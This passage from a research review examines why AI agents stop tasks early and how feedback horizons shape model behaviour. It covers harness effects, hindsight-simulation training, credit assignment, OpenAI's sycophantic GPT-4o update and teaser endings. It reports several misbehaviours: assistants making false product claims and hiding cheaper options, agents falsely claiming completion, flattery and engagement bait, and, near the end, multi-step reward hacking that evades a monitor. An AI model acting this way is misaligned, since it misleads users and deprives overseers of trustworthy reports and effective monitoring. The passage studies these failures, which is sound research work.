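Poor self-checking and lack of ability are hard to tell apart. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a program-verified route through each case. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 30 to 92 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44 to 97 percent for Muse Spark 1.2. Both models could therefore carry out the work, and Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty was finding the route. But a route also shows the agent what remains to be done. Giving the agent only a list of the required outcomes would show how much of the improvement comes from knowing when to stop.

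The harness, the software that gives the agent its instructions and carries out its commands, can have a very large effect on results. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 50 finance tasks in two harnesses. It completed 18 percent in the benchmark's own harness and 84 percent in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and the number of failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. The tool interface, the route to the model and the handling of long histories all changed together, so we can't tell which was responsible. OpenAI may also have trained the model to work in Codex, in which case its habits could depend on a familiar setting.

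The wording of the instructions may have contributed too. SkillHorizon's harness allowed agents to end a task "whether complete or incomplete", as long as they accurately stated what remained. An agent that stopped with most of the work undone was therefore doing something the instructions allowed, and may have reported the gap honestly. *NL2Repo-Bench* found almost no effect from changing the harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39 and 40 percent in three different ones. The harness's effect must depend heavily on the model and the software, so a stop rate from a single harness is poor evidence about the model's training.

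A model might also stop early because it objects to the work, but this seems unlikely when the task is making bookings or publishing routine documents.

None of the benchmarks compared a model before and after training on preference comparisons, or varied how much of the work a judge saw. They therefore can't rule out an effect from ratings of single replies, but they give little reason to treat those ratings as the main cause of early stopping. The differences between models are also evidence against any cause that all developers share. The best-supported explanation is that agents often misjudge what remains to be done, and that the harness can make this much better or worse.

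### Restarting, refusing and checking

Developers can recover some of the lost work without retraining the model. Zheng and colleagues used the recorded runs to calculate what would have happened if the harness had started a fresh run whenever an agent stopped early. They took the first run up to its stop, filled the remaining time with another recorded run by the same model on the same task, and kept the best score from either run. The table shows this rule and two variations.

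| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restart when the agent stops, keep the best result | A single run | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Restart when the agent stops, keep the last result | A single run | −7.7 | −8.6 |
| Also restart after 20% of the budget without improvement | Restarting only when the agent stops | −4.6 | −11.5 |

The gains come from using time the agent left unused. Restarting added agent time equal to 26 percent of a task's budget on AutoLab and 20 percent on FrontierSWE, and it most helped the models that stopped earliest. GPT-5.5 gained 13.4 points on AutoLab and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 7.3. The averages are probably a little low, because the calculation sometimes used all the recorded runs before reaching the time limit.

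Restarting an agent that is stuck but still working hurts performance because it discards the agent's progress. Zheng and colleagues also tested replacing a working run with a fresh one a tenth of the way through the budget, which lowered scores by 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE. All these figures assume that an agent works the same way when the harness announces a shorter budget. That is plausible for agents that rarely check the time, but only live runs could confirm it.

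A harness can also refuse the stop and tell the agent to keep working. The recorded runs can't show what this would do, since nobody made the stopped agents continue. Zheng and colleagues cite two benchmarks that refused stops. In EdgeBench, 31 to 43 percent of the gains models made between the second and twelfth hours came after the sixth, but there was no comparison group that could stop freely. In Infrathon, refusing to let agents stop raised scores by 7 to 25 percent, but only in three selected runs. Refusing a stop might work better than a restart, which discards the agent's progress. It might also produce hours of pointless changes if the agent still treats the work as finished.

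Some agents instead need to stop sooner. Zheng and colleagues tested a rule that ends a run when its headroom suggests that more work isn't worth the time, and restarts the agent if it stops by itself. With an average of half the full budget per task, the rule scored 5.9 points higher on AutoLab and 5.4 points higher on FrontierSWE than the best simpler rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which tended to keep working long after progress slowed, gained 14.2 points on AutoLab, while models that stopped early gained almost nothing over simple restarts. The rule works best with other models' scores on the same task, which an ordinary user won't have.

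Asking the agent to check its own work isn't enough. SkillHorizon instructed agents to compare the goal with the results before finishing, and its software then prompted them to confirm. BABA-Bench required agents to link each claim in their closing summary to evidence, yet a third of the clear completion claims were false. An agent that overlooked a requirement will probably overlook it again when reviewing its work.

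A stronger check would compare the work with a list of requirements that the agent didn't write, and send any missing items back to the agent. Zheng and colleagues cite one system that keeps an agent working until a separate verifier confirms that the work is complete, and another that accepts a claim of completion only if the log contains evidence for it. These checks are easiest to build for tasks like processing 81 pages, where software can count what is missing. For a legal analysis or a research project, someone has to decide in advance what a complete result contains, and an agent that satisfies an incomplete list will still stop too soon.

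## Immediate ratings compared with later outcomes

Software can immediately count how many pages an agent has published, but it may take days or months to find out that advice was wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy usually rates the reply before the television arrives. If early judgment is the problem, a model trained on delayed feedback, given after the consequences have appeared, should behave differently.

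### Foresight and hindsight

Liang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. It depends on the difference between two estimates of how much a conversation benefits the user:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s, z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[U(s, z)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as which features each television has. The user's state of mind after the conversation is $z$, which affects what they buy, and $U$ is the benefit that follows. The foresight value averages over $b$, what the user now believes about the world. The hindsight value averages over $w$, the beliefs of a simulator that hasn't read the conversation. The assistant's words can change what the user buys in both formulas, but they can change the purchase's estimated value only in the foresight formula.

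Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution, and the cheapest television's listing doesn't give its resolution. About 30 percent of such televisions have 8K. A television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, one without it is worth −1, and no purchase is worth 0. If the assistant claims that the television has 8K, the customer buys it and expects a benefit of 1, but the average benefit is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who believes the claim prefers it to the admission 73 percent of the time. A rater who knows the average benefit prefers the admission 60 percent of the time.

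In one conversation, a customer needed a television that could play 3D movies, and the listing for the cheapest one, at $953, didn't mention 3D. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that the television had this feature, and the customer bought it. This false claim is a small case of premature closure, because it settled a question that the listing left open. The assistant trained on later ratings pointed out that the listing didn't specify 3D support, and the customer paid $1,475 for a television that had it.

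Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the consequences a rater hasn't seen can matter. If the rater sees $N$ further steps, the unseen remainder can change the difference between two scores by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount per step and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 if the rater sees no consequences, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The result assumes that raters correctly weigh whatever they do see.

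### The simulated shop

In the main experiment, each customer chose between three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the full list, but the customer had to ask. The customer had one essential requirement and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's actual benefit, which they call true utility, by a simple rule:

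- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.77.

A large Llama model played the customer and compared the service at two shops. It produced two sets of 10,000 training comparisons, one made right after deciding what to buy and the other after learning whether its purchase met the requirement. The table shows results for Llama 2 under two training methods, with satisfaction and benefit both on a scale from −1 to 1.

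| Training method | Ratings used | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directly on comparisons | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Directly on comparisons | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| With a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. With immediate ratings, the reward-model method produced worse results than training directly on the comparisons.

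Training on immediate ratings also made Llama 3 somewhat less accurate outside the shopping task. On a test of recognizing false answers to questions, it was right 57 percent of the time before this training and 50 percent afterwards, which is no better than guessing. After training on the later ratings, it was right 58 percent of the time.

The two versions of the assistant differed only in their labels, so the labels must have caused the difference in behavior. But the later rater also knew more. The product list already existed when the immediate rater gave its rating, and a rater with access to the list would have caught the false claim immediately. Liang and colleagues distinguish failing to see something from failing to predict it, but in this shop the two are nearly the same. The experiment therefore supports checking claims at least as much as it supports waiting.

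### Human customers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with an assistant based on Llama 3. Half used the version trained on immediate ratings, and half used the version trained on later ones. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or about prices, and received replies the model had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

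| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, customers were almost equally satisfied with the two assistants. Once they learned what they had bought, their satisfaction with the first assistant fell by more than a point. The ratings people gave before they knew the outcome correlated with how much they benefited from the second assistant, but there was no significant correlation for the first.

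The stakes in this study were very low because participants received their requirement from the researchers and spent no money of their own. They typically finished in about five minutes, so the "later" rating came moments after the first. (Liang and colleagues call the return rate "regret", which is different from the segment regret defined earlier.) The study shows that people revise their ratings when they discover a false claim, but not how they would feel about a vague or hasty answer whose problems appeared gradually.

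### What a simulation leaves out

Simulated outcomes are inexpensive and spare real people the consequences of bad advice, but they are useful only if they resemble what people do. In a separate check, 30 people compared the same pair of shops in each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the simulated customer in all ten, and the simulated purchases matched people's purchases 95 percent of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, however, and a simulator that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match all ten about 6 percent of the time.

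The method can help even when the simulator isn't very good. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, the actual benefit after training with a reward model was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator. Because the simulator doesn't read the conversation, the assistant can't gain by misleading it. But consistent errors in the simulator would still distort training. If it wrongly predicted that cheap televisions soon break, the assistant would learn to recommend expensive ones, even if the conversation was honest.

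The assistant can also exploit what the simulation leaves out. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on later ratings mentioned only the $950 one and said that no other dishwasher met the requirement. The customer bought it and confirmed that the racks were adjustable. Customers in the simulation learned only about the product they bought, so the customer had no reason to complain. This purchase scores 0.81 under the benefit rule, so the score reflects a loss that the customer never noticed.

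A simulated shop is also an easy case because its outcomes come from a table, and no such table exists for career advice or for whether a novelist should leave a mystery unsolved. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. In such cases, a simulated outcome is only a prediction, which may be better informed than the rater's but could still be wrong.

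### The GPT-4o update

In one well-documented case, immediate feedback misled OpenAI about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and users soon complained about its flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who asked, as a joke, about opening a cafe that served soggy cereal. ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before the user's first message. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

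OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company called this an "early assessment" and published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

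A user who clicks thumbs-up knows more than a hired rater, because they know what they wanted and have seen the whole conversation so far. But they still rate the advice before acting on it. For example, a user who asks for advice on opening a cereal cafe rates the response before the cafe has any customers.

OpenAI had also tried the new model on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It trusted the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

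Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*. Four of them said that users of the trial version OpenAI chose preferred its replies and were also more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that this version was too eager to flatter users and keep the conversation going. Return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, yet this version did better on both. Measuring over a longer period therefore doesn't help much if the developer measures the wrong thing.

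*Fortune* attributed the flattery to an attempt to optimize for engagement, and quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's guess that it came from testing different personalities on users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI optimized for immediate gratification. The thumbs-up reward supports part of that argument, but OpenAI hasn't said that it rewarded the model during training for return visits or longer conversations. According to the employees, the rate at which users returned influenced which finished version the company released. Choosing the most popular of a handful of versions can also favor flattery, though much less efficiently than training the model on the same measure millions of times.

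Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025) that he considers such problems a side effect of how developers train models to be helpful and controllable. He also warned that training a model not to flatter may only teach it to avoid flattery that people would notice.

The thumbs-up reward is probably only part of the explanation. OpenAI restored a version from March, but according to the *Times*, that version was among those Sam Altman, the chief executive, meant when he called the last couple of updates too sycophantic. The April changes therefore seem to have strengthened an existing tendency. OpenAI may also have intended some of the eagerness to continue, since its *Model Release Notes* for April 25 described the updated model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

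The episode is good evidence that immediate ratings can push a widely used model in a direction its developers don't want, but much weaker evidence that they push it towards premature closure. When the model approved of the cereal cafe, it did settle a question that deserved more discussion. But the testers complained that the model prolonged conversations, which is the opposite of ending too soon.

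OpenAI promised to revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Its more detailed list of changes included tests for flattery, an optional early trial for users and more weight for expert testers, but no measure of how satisfied people were weeks later. Commercial pressure also continued. GPT-5, released that August, flattered people less, and some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told the *Times* that the company tracks whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful to them.

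### Teaser endings

By early 2026, many ChatGPT users were complaining about replies that needlessly prolonged conversations. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a reply about a layered haircut called a wolf cut that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" without saying what it was. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment by Lila Shroff of *The Atlantic*, in which ChatGPT kept offering headache remedies, each supposedly faster than the last.

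On March 16, 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". The release note doesn't explain where the phrasing came from. OpenAI seems to have had no objection to milder versions two weeks earlier. In its launch post for the model, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), a sample answer about baseball ends by offering to explain why the offseason felt quiet, "which is actually an interesting signal about MLB's next phase". The older model's answer, shown beside it, ends with a similar offer.

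A teaser at the end of a reply keeps the conversation going but leaves the reply incomplete. If it hints at a mistake to avoid with a wolf cut, someone about to get one would be better off learning what the mistake is immediately. A rater who saw only the reply might mark it down for this, while a developer who counted messages might consider it a success.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on what training counts. Suppose a complete reply gets a rating of 0.8 and leads to 0.3 further messages on average, while a reply that saves one tip for later gets 0.6 and leads to 1.2. Either way, the user eventually receives help worth 0.8, minus 0.1 for the time each further message takes. The last column assumes even odds at the start and β = 0.2.

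| What training counts | Complete reply | Reply with teaser | Odds after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the reply | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.7 to 1 for the complete reply |
| Further messages | 0.30 | 1.20 | 90 to 1 for the teaser |
| Help received minus the user's time | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1.6 to 1 for the complete reply |

In this case, the longer-horizon measure favors the worse reply, even though people rating single replies prefer the better one. If ChatGPT's teasers had come from training on continued use, they would show that a longer horizon can stop a model from closing too early but lead it to prolong conversations needlessly.

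The available evidence points to a different cause, the system prompt. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a blog post from the time, reports tests of models without one. The question "How can I rake my yard?" often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website, but none appeared in 450 runs across OpenAI's GPT-5 models. If 1 percent of such replies had ended in a teaser, the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 percent. Another 864 runs on assorted questions, with eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also produced none.

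The timing also suggests a change in instructions. Teasers seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once, and the post's author could still produce one on March 16 but not on March 17. Retraining several models would normally take longer. OpenAI had also used the system prompt to adjust ChatGPT's personality in January 2026. The evidence is indirect, though, because OpenAI hasn't published the prompt or confirmed the explanation, and the author inferred from users' posts when the teasers began.

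The author acknowledges that a system prompt may also have brought out a tendency that training had already created. Even without a system prompt, the models often ended replies by plainly offering related help. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 71 percent of replies and GPT-5.3 in 19 percent, compared with 16 to 18 percent for the three Claude models and 6 to 7 percent for the two Gemini models. These offers must come from some part of training, perhaps the example responses. A model that often makes them might turn them into teasers after a small change in its instructions. Running the same system prompt on models with high and low rates of plain offers would test this.

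Nothing public shows that OpenAI rewarded any model for keeping people talking. In the same month as the teasers, it promoted another model, GPT-5.4, as needing "less back and forth". The teasers are therefore good evidence that models can leave things open when instructed to, but not that training on continued use taught them to.

In January 2026, OpenAI also reduced the default thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. This is a rare documented case of user preference shortening a model's work, though OpenAI did it by changing a setting rather than by training the model, and users could still select longer thinking. OpenAI describes these adjustments as attempts to balance speed and quality, but it hasn't published how many answers got worse.

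### Help that makes later work harder

In education, researchers can measure the later outcome directly by testing students without the chatbot. Bastani and colleagues did this in a field experiment in high school mathematics. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* reports that students in the experiment with unrestricted access to a GPT-4-based tutor did better during practice but worse afterwards, when they worked without it. A version with guardrails designed to promote learning largely avoided this harm.

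The students' practice scores are like an immediate rating, because they rise when the chatbot supplies a good answer. The later test measures whether the student can solve the next problem alone, which the practice scores don't. A developer who trained a tutor on practice scores would probably favor the unrestricted version. A complete answer can be premature closure for a student, since it ends the problem before they have worked on it.

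The trial provides only limited evidence about RLHF. It compared two tutor setups, so it doesn't show that ratings had taught GPT-4 to answer too readily. Practice scores also aren't satisfaction ratings, and students might have disliked the unrestricted tutor or realized that they were learning less.

Chatbot help doesn't always harm learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) compared ChatGPT's hints, human tutors' hints and no help in an experiment with 274 people across four areas of mathematics. Only ChatGPT's hints led to significantly greater learning than no help, although the two kinds of hints didn't differ significantly. Because the hints were part of the teaching material, rather than responses to whatever students chose to ask a chatbot, the form of the help seems to matter more than whether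 a model wrote it.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study in which 981 people used it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI cautions that this is a correlation, and the reason may be that lonely or distressed people talk to chatbots more. The finding is still a reason not to treat frequent use as proof of benefit. A developer who optimized for long-term use or approval could also end up rewarding manipulation.

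The *Times* also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some after weeks of daily use. These cases show that people can keep returning to conversations that harm them, but not how common this is or how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

No field study of ordinary advice seems to have asked people to rate a conversation when it ends and again after they have lived with the result. The imaginary shopping trips come closest. A chatbot company could run a real version by randomly assigning users to two models, then asking them a week or a month later whether they followed the advice and how it turned out. It would have to allow for missing answers, since people who stopped using the chatbot after bad advice would be less likely to reply.

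## Feedback on whole trajectories: methods, costs and risks

Trajectory-level feedback is a judgment of a complete conversation or task rather than a single reply, such as a user's report after a week that some advice worked. Raters don't have to predict what a reply will lead to, but their feedback doesn't show which replies contributed to the outcome. To learn from it, a training algorithm has to divide the credit among the replies, a problem called credit assignment.

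### Dividing the credit

The simplest method gives every step the same credit. In the setup that *Self-Credit* (2026) describes for agents, the model attempts a task several times, and each run gets a reward $R$ of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm then compares each run with the rest of its group:

$$\text{advantage of run } j = \frac{R_j - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards}}$$

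If 2 of 8 runs succeed, each successful run has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed run has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every action in the successful runs more likely and every action in the failed runs less likely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, points out that a wrong tool call at turn 3 of a failed run therefore gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Over many runs, such errors in assigning credit tend to average out, because useful actions appear more often in successful runs. But if all eight runs fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

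Gao, Zhan and colleagues changed the conversation at a single turn to get a clearer signal. Their method, which Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, call REFUEL, has four steps:

1. The model talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two different replies at that point and continues both conversations to the end.
3. A reward model scores each complete conversation.
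4. The difference between the scores serves as an estimate of how much better one reply was than the other.

The two conversations are identical up to the chosen turn, so nothing before it can explain the difference. Chance events later on make each estimate noisy, but it is correct on average for the current model. If $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, training minimizes

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}\right] - \left[r(\text{conversation with } y) - r(\text{conversation with } y')\right]\right)^2$$

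where π is the probability that the model gives a reply and η controls how far one round of training moves it. Suppose a clarifying question leads to a conversation that scores 2, and a guess leads to one that scores 1. With η at 0.5, the formula is smallest when the odds of asking instead of guessing rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way and compared it with versions that learned only from the last reply of a conversation. They then used GPT-4 to compare each version's conversations with the original model's. The versions below all use the same underlying algorithm.

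| What the model learned from | Average win rate | Win rate at turn 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored last replies in stored conversations | 46.7% | 42.2% |
| Its own last replies in stored conversations | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| Its own last replies in its own conversations | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| Replies at any turn of its own conversations, scored at the end (REFUEL) | 56.6% | 58.6% |

Training on the model's own replies instead of stored ones added 2.7 points on average, nearly half of the average improvement, and 9.4 points at turn 5. A model trained only on stored conversations never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier replies. Carrying credit back from the end of a conversation added another 2.4 points on average, but the gap of 0.8 points at turn 5 is well within chance for 500 test conversations. Every test conversation ran for five turns, so the results can't show whether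 the model became less likely to end conversations too early.

### Comparing complete conversations

REFUEL relies on a reward model that scores each conversation. The algorithm in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* can learn directly from choices between two complete conversations. The researchers justify this with the short-horizon account, in which raters can't easily judge a clarifying question until they see what it leads to.

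The algorithm looks for a model that does well against any rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a rater prefers a conversation by model π to one by model π′. The best π wins at least half of its comparisons against every other model. This objective makes sense even if preferences are circular, which no set of scores can represent. For example, raters might prefer lectures to quizzes, quizzes to discussions and discussions to lectures. To assign credit to a reply, the algorithm estimates how likely the conversation, once finished, is to beat a complete conversation by the rival model. During training, the rival is the current model.

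In the main experiment, a small model learned to teach a simulated student. The researchers compared training on whole conversations with two kinds of single-turn training. In one, an AI judge chose between two replies and was told to consider their effect on the whole conversation. In the other, the researchers continued the conversation from each reply, and the judge compared the resulting conversations.

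When all three methods used a reward model, the model trained on whole conversations won about 60 percent of comparisons against each of the other two. The model trained on actual continuations won 48.5 percent against the one trained on predicted effects, so showing the judge what happened next gave no advantage while the training horizon stayed at one turn. The researchers suspect that the labels became inaccurate as the model changed. Labels based on later turns did help in the earlier experiments on clarifying questions and on CollabLLM. All the judges in the teaching experiment were AI models, and the largest trained model had only 3 billion parameters.

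Any such method needs a judge that can evaluate a long conversation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that the data for training reward models mostly consists of pairs of conversations that differ only in the last turn. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write pairs that differed over up to five turns. For the losing conversation in each pair, Gemini slightly altered each of the user's requests and answered the altered version, so the assistant seemed to misread the user turn after turn.

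Adding 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones raised a reward model's accuracy on a mostly single-turn test from 85.7 to 87.2 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro also preferred the conversations produced when the reward model chose among candidate replies over three turns. However, the losing assistant gives a worse reply at every turn, so a judge could pick the winner without foresight. To teach foresight, the data would need cases where a reply that looks worse at first, such as a question, leads to a better conversation.

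Human judgments of whole conversations are also hard to model. In the INTERMT data, which mixes text and images, Chen and colleagues found that modeling worked better for people's judgments of single turns than for their judgments of whole conversations. When they asked five commercial models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between two conversations, the models agreed with people only 51 to 55 percent of the time, and they did no better on single turns. These results give little reason to replace human raters with AI judges.

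### What a verdict costs

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to finish a task, and a rater needs a minute to read each step and half a minute to give a verdict.

| Method | Verdicts | Total rating time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater judges the finished run | 1 | 51 minutes |
| One rater reads the run in order and judges every step | 50 | 75 minutes |
| A different rater judges each step after reading everything before it | 50 | 22 hours |

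A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so a rater who judges every step of a 50-step trajectory can supply up to 50 times as much as one who gives a single overall verdict. Judging every step takes about 50% longer. The advantage disappears if the developer sends each step to a different person, because raters then spend most of their time reading steps that others have also read.

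The difference matters most when a single step has a small effect. Suppose that checking a file raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent. A researcher would need about 1,570 runs with the check and 1,570 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect from verdicts on finished runs, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If 70 percent of raters recognize the check as the better step, fewer than 50 direct comparisons would be enough. An algorithm learns about many steps from the same runs, so it doesn't need 3,000 new runs for each one, but it still has to separate small effects from a lot of noise.

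Verdicts on whole runs are noisy, but they don't depend on anyone recognizing the value of the check in advance. Step ratings do, so if 70 percent of raters think the check is a waste of time, 50 comparisons will teach the model to skip it, and more comparisons will only strengthen the mistake.

Longer tasks also delay training. If each step takes the agent six minutes, a rater can judge the first step after six minutes but must wait five hours to judge a whole 50-step run. Developers can run many tasks in parallel, but they must run training rounds one after another because each round needs feedback on the latest model. If an outcome takes a month to appear, ten rounds take ten months. RLHS avoids this wait by simulating outcomes, but it depends on the simulator's accuracy.

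### Segments as a compromise

Rating segments can reduce reading time without ignoring the future. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes that a rater adds up the rewards in a segment and then estimates what the current model will achieve afterwards. This is easier than judging by regret, which requires raters to know the best possible continuation.

Assmus and colleagues derive a limit on the error in estimating how good a model is from such ratings. With probability $1-\delta$, the error is at most

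$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

where $L$ is the segment length, $N$ is the total number of steps that raters see, γ is the discount per step and ν is the largest error in a rater's estimate of the future. Longer segments increase the first term, because the same reading time covers fewer of them. They reduce the second term, because the rater has to imagine less.

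For example, let γ be 0.95, $N$ be 100,000 and δ be 0.05. If each step has a reward between 0 and 1, no run can be worth more than 20. The table shows the limit for a rater with poor foresight and one with good.

| Segment length | Estimates off by up to 10 | Estimates off by up to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 10.12 | 1.12 |
| 30 steps | 2.92 | 0.89 |
| 90 steps | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| 200 steps | 1.72 | 1.72 |

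The best length is about 90 steps for the first rater and 30 for the second. A developer who doubts the raters' foresight should therefore show them more of the work, up to a point.

In a simulated running task, Assmus and colleagues found that the best segment length increased with the rating budget, as the formula predicts. But they calculated each segment's end-state value from the rewards the robot went on to earn, so the simulated ratings reflected what happened next. In a language experiment, they used comparisons of either sentences or whole passages to train a model to write less toxic text. As the passages got longer, training on sentences became faster and training on whole passages became slower. However, a classifier can score a sentence's toxicity without the text that follows it, so this experiment doesn't test foresight.

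### Partial credit

Agent developers often use intermediate checks instead of human ratings. A program can give credit for finding the right file, passing some of the tests or completing one part of a report. The agent then gets useful feedback even from failed runs. The developer also avoids paying for step-by-step annotation, which *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) mentions as a drawback of step-level reward models.

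Partial credit can also reintroduce the short-horizon bias. Suppose two agents each have 50 steps to answer a research question in a four-section report. One starts writing immediately, while the other reads the sources first, so it has time for only three sections but reaches the right conclusion more often.

| | Quick agent | Careful agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sections written | 4 | 3 |
| Correct conclusions | 40% | 70% |
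| Average reward with 0.15 per section and 0.40 for the conclusion | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Average reward with 0.075 per section and 0.70 for the conclusion | 0.58 | 0.72 |

With the larger reward for sections, training favors the agent that skips preparation, even though its conclusions are wrong more often than right. The reward still includes the final verdict, but visible progress outweighs it.

Some recent methods use intermediate information without letting it replace the final result. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links checks inside the program that verifies a task to the actions behind their results. It keeps the original final reward and uses these links only to shift credit between actions, leaving the credit unchanged when the evidence is unclear. The method clearly improved on outcome-only training in text-based household tasks and simulated shopping, and tests showed that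 extra rewards for passing checks could not by themselves explain the improvement.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole run with credit for individual steps, and sets the mixture based on how improbable the model's output was at each step. *TRCA* (2026) instead uses step rewards based on a list of criteria as the main learning signal. It depends more on the foresight of whoever wrote the criteria, since a preparatory step that isn't on the list may earn nothing.

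### Plans the overseer doesn't understand

The case for longer horizons depends on a better verdict at the end meaning better work. Farquhar and colleagues object that an agent trained on final results can discover plans that score well for reasons its overseer doesn't see. They call this multi-step reward hacking when the developer wouldn't want the plan and at least two of its steps have to work together to earn the reward.

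One example of an opaque plan is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Go has an exact definition of winning, so people could trust AlphaGo to have found a good move. But most rewards for ordinary work are imperfect, so a baffling plan may be a discovery or a way to exploit the reward, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. Better monitoring helps only if the overseer can recognize the problem, and training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

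Farquhar and colleagues showed this with simulated loan applications. A model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

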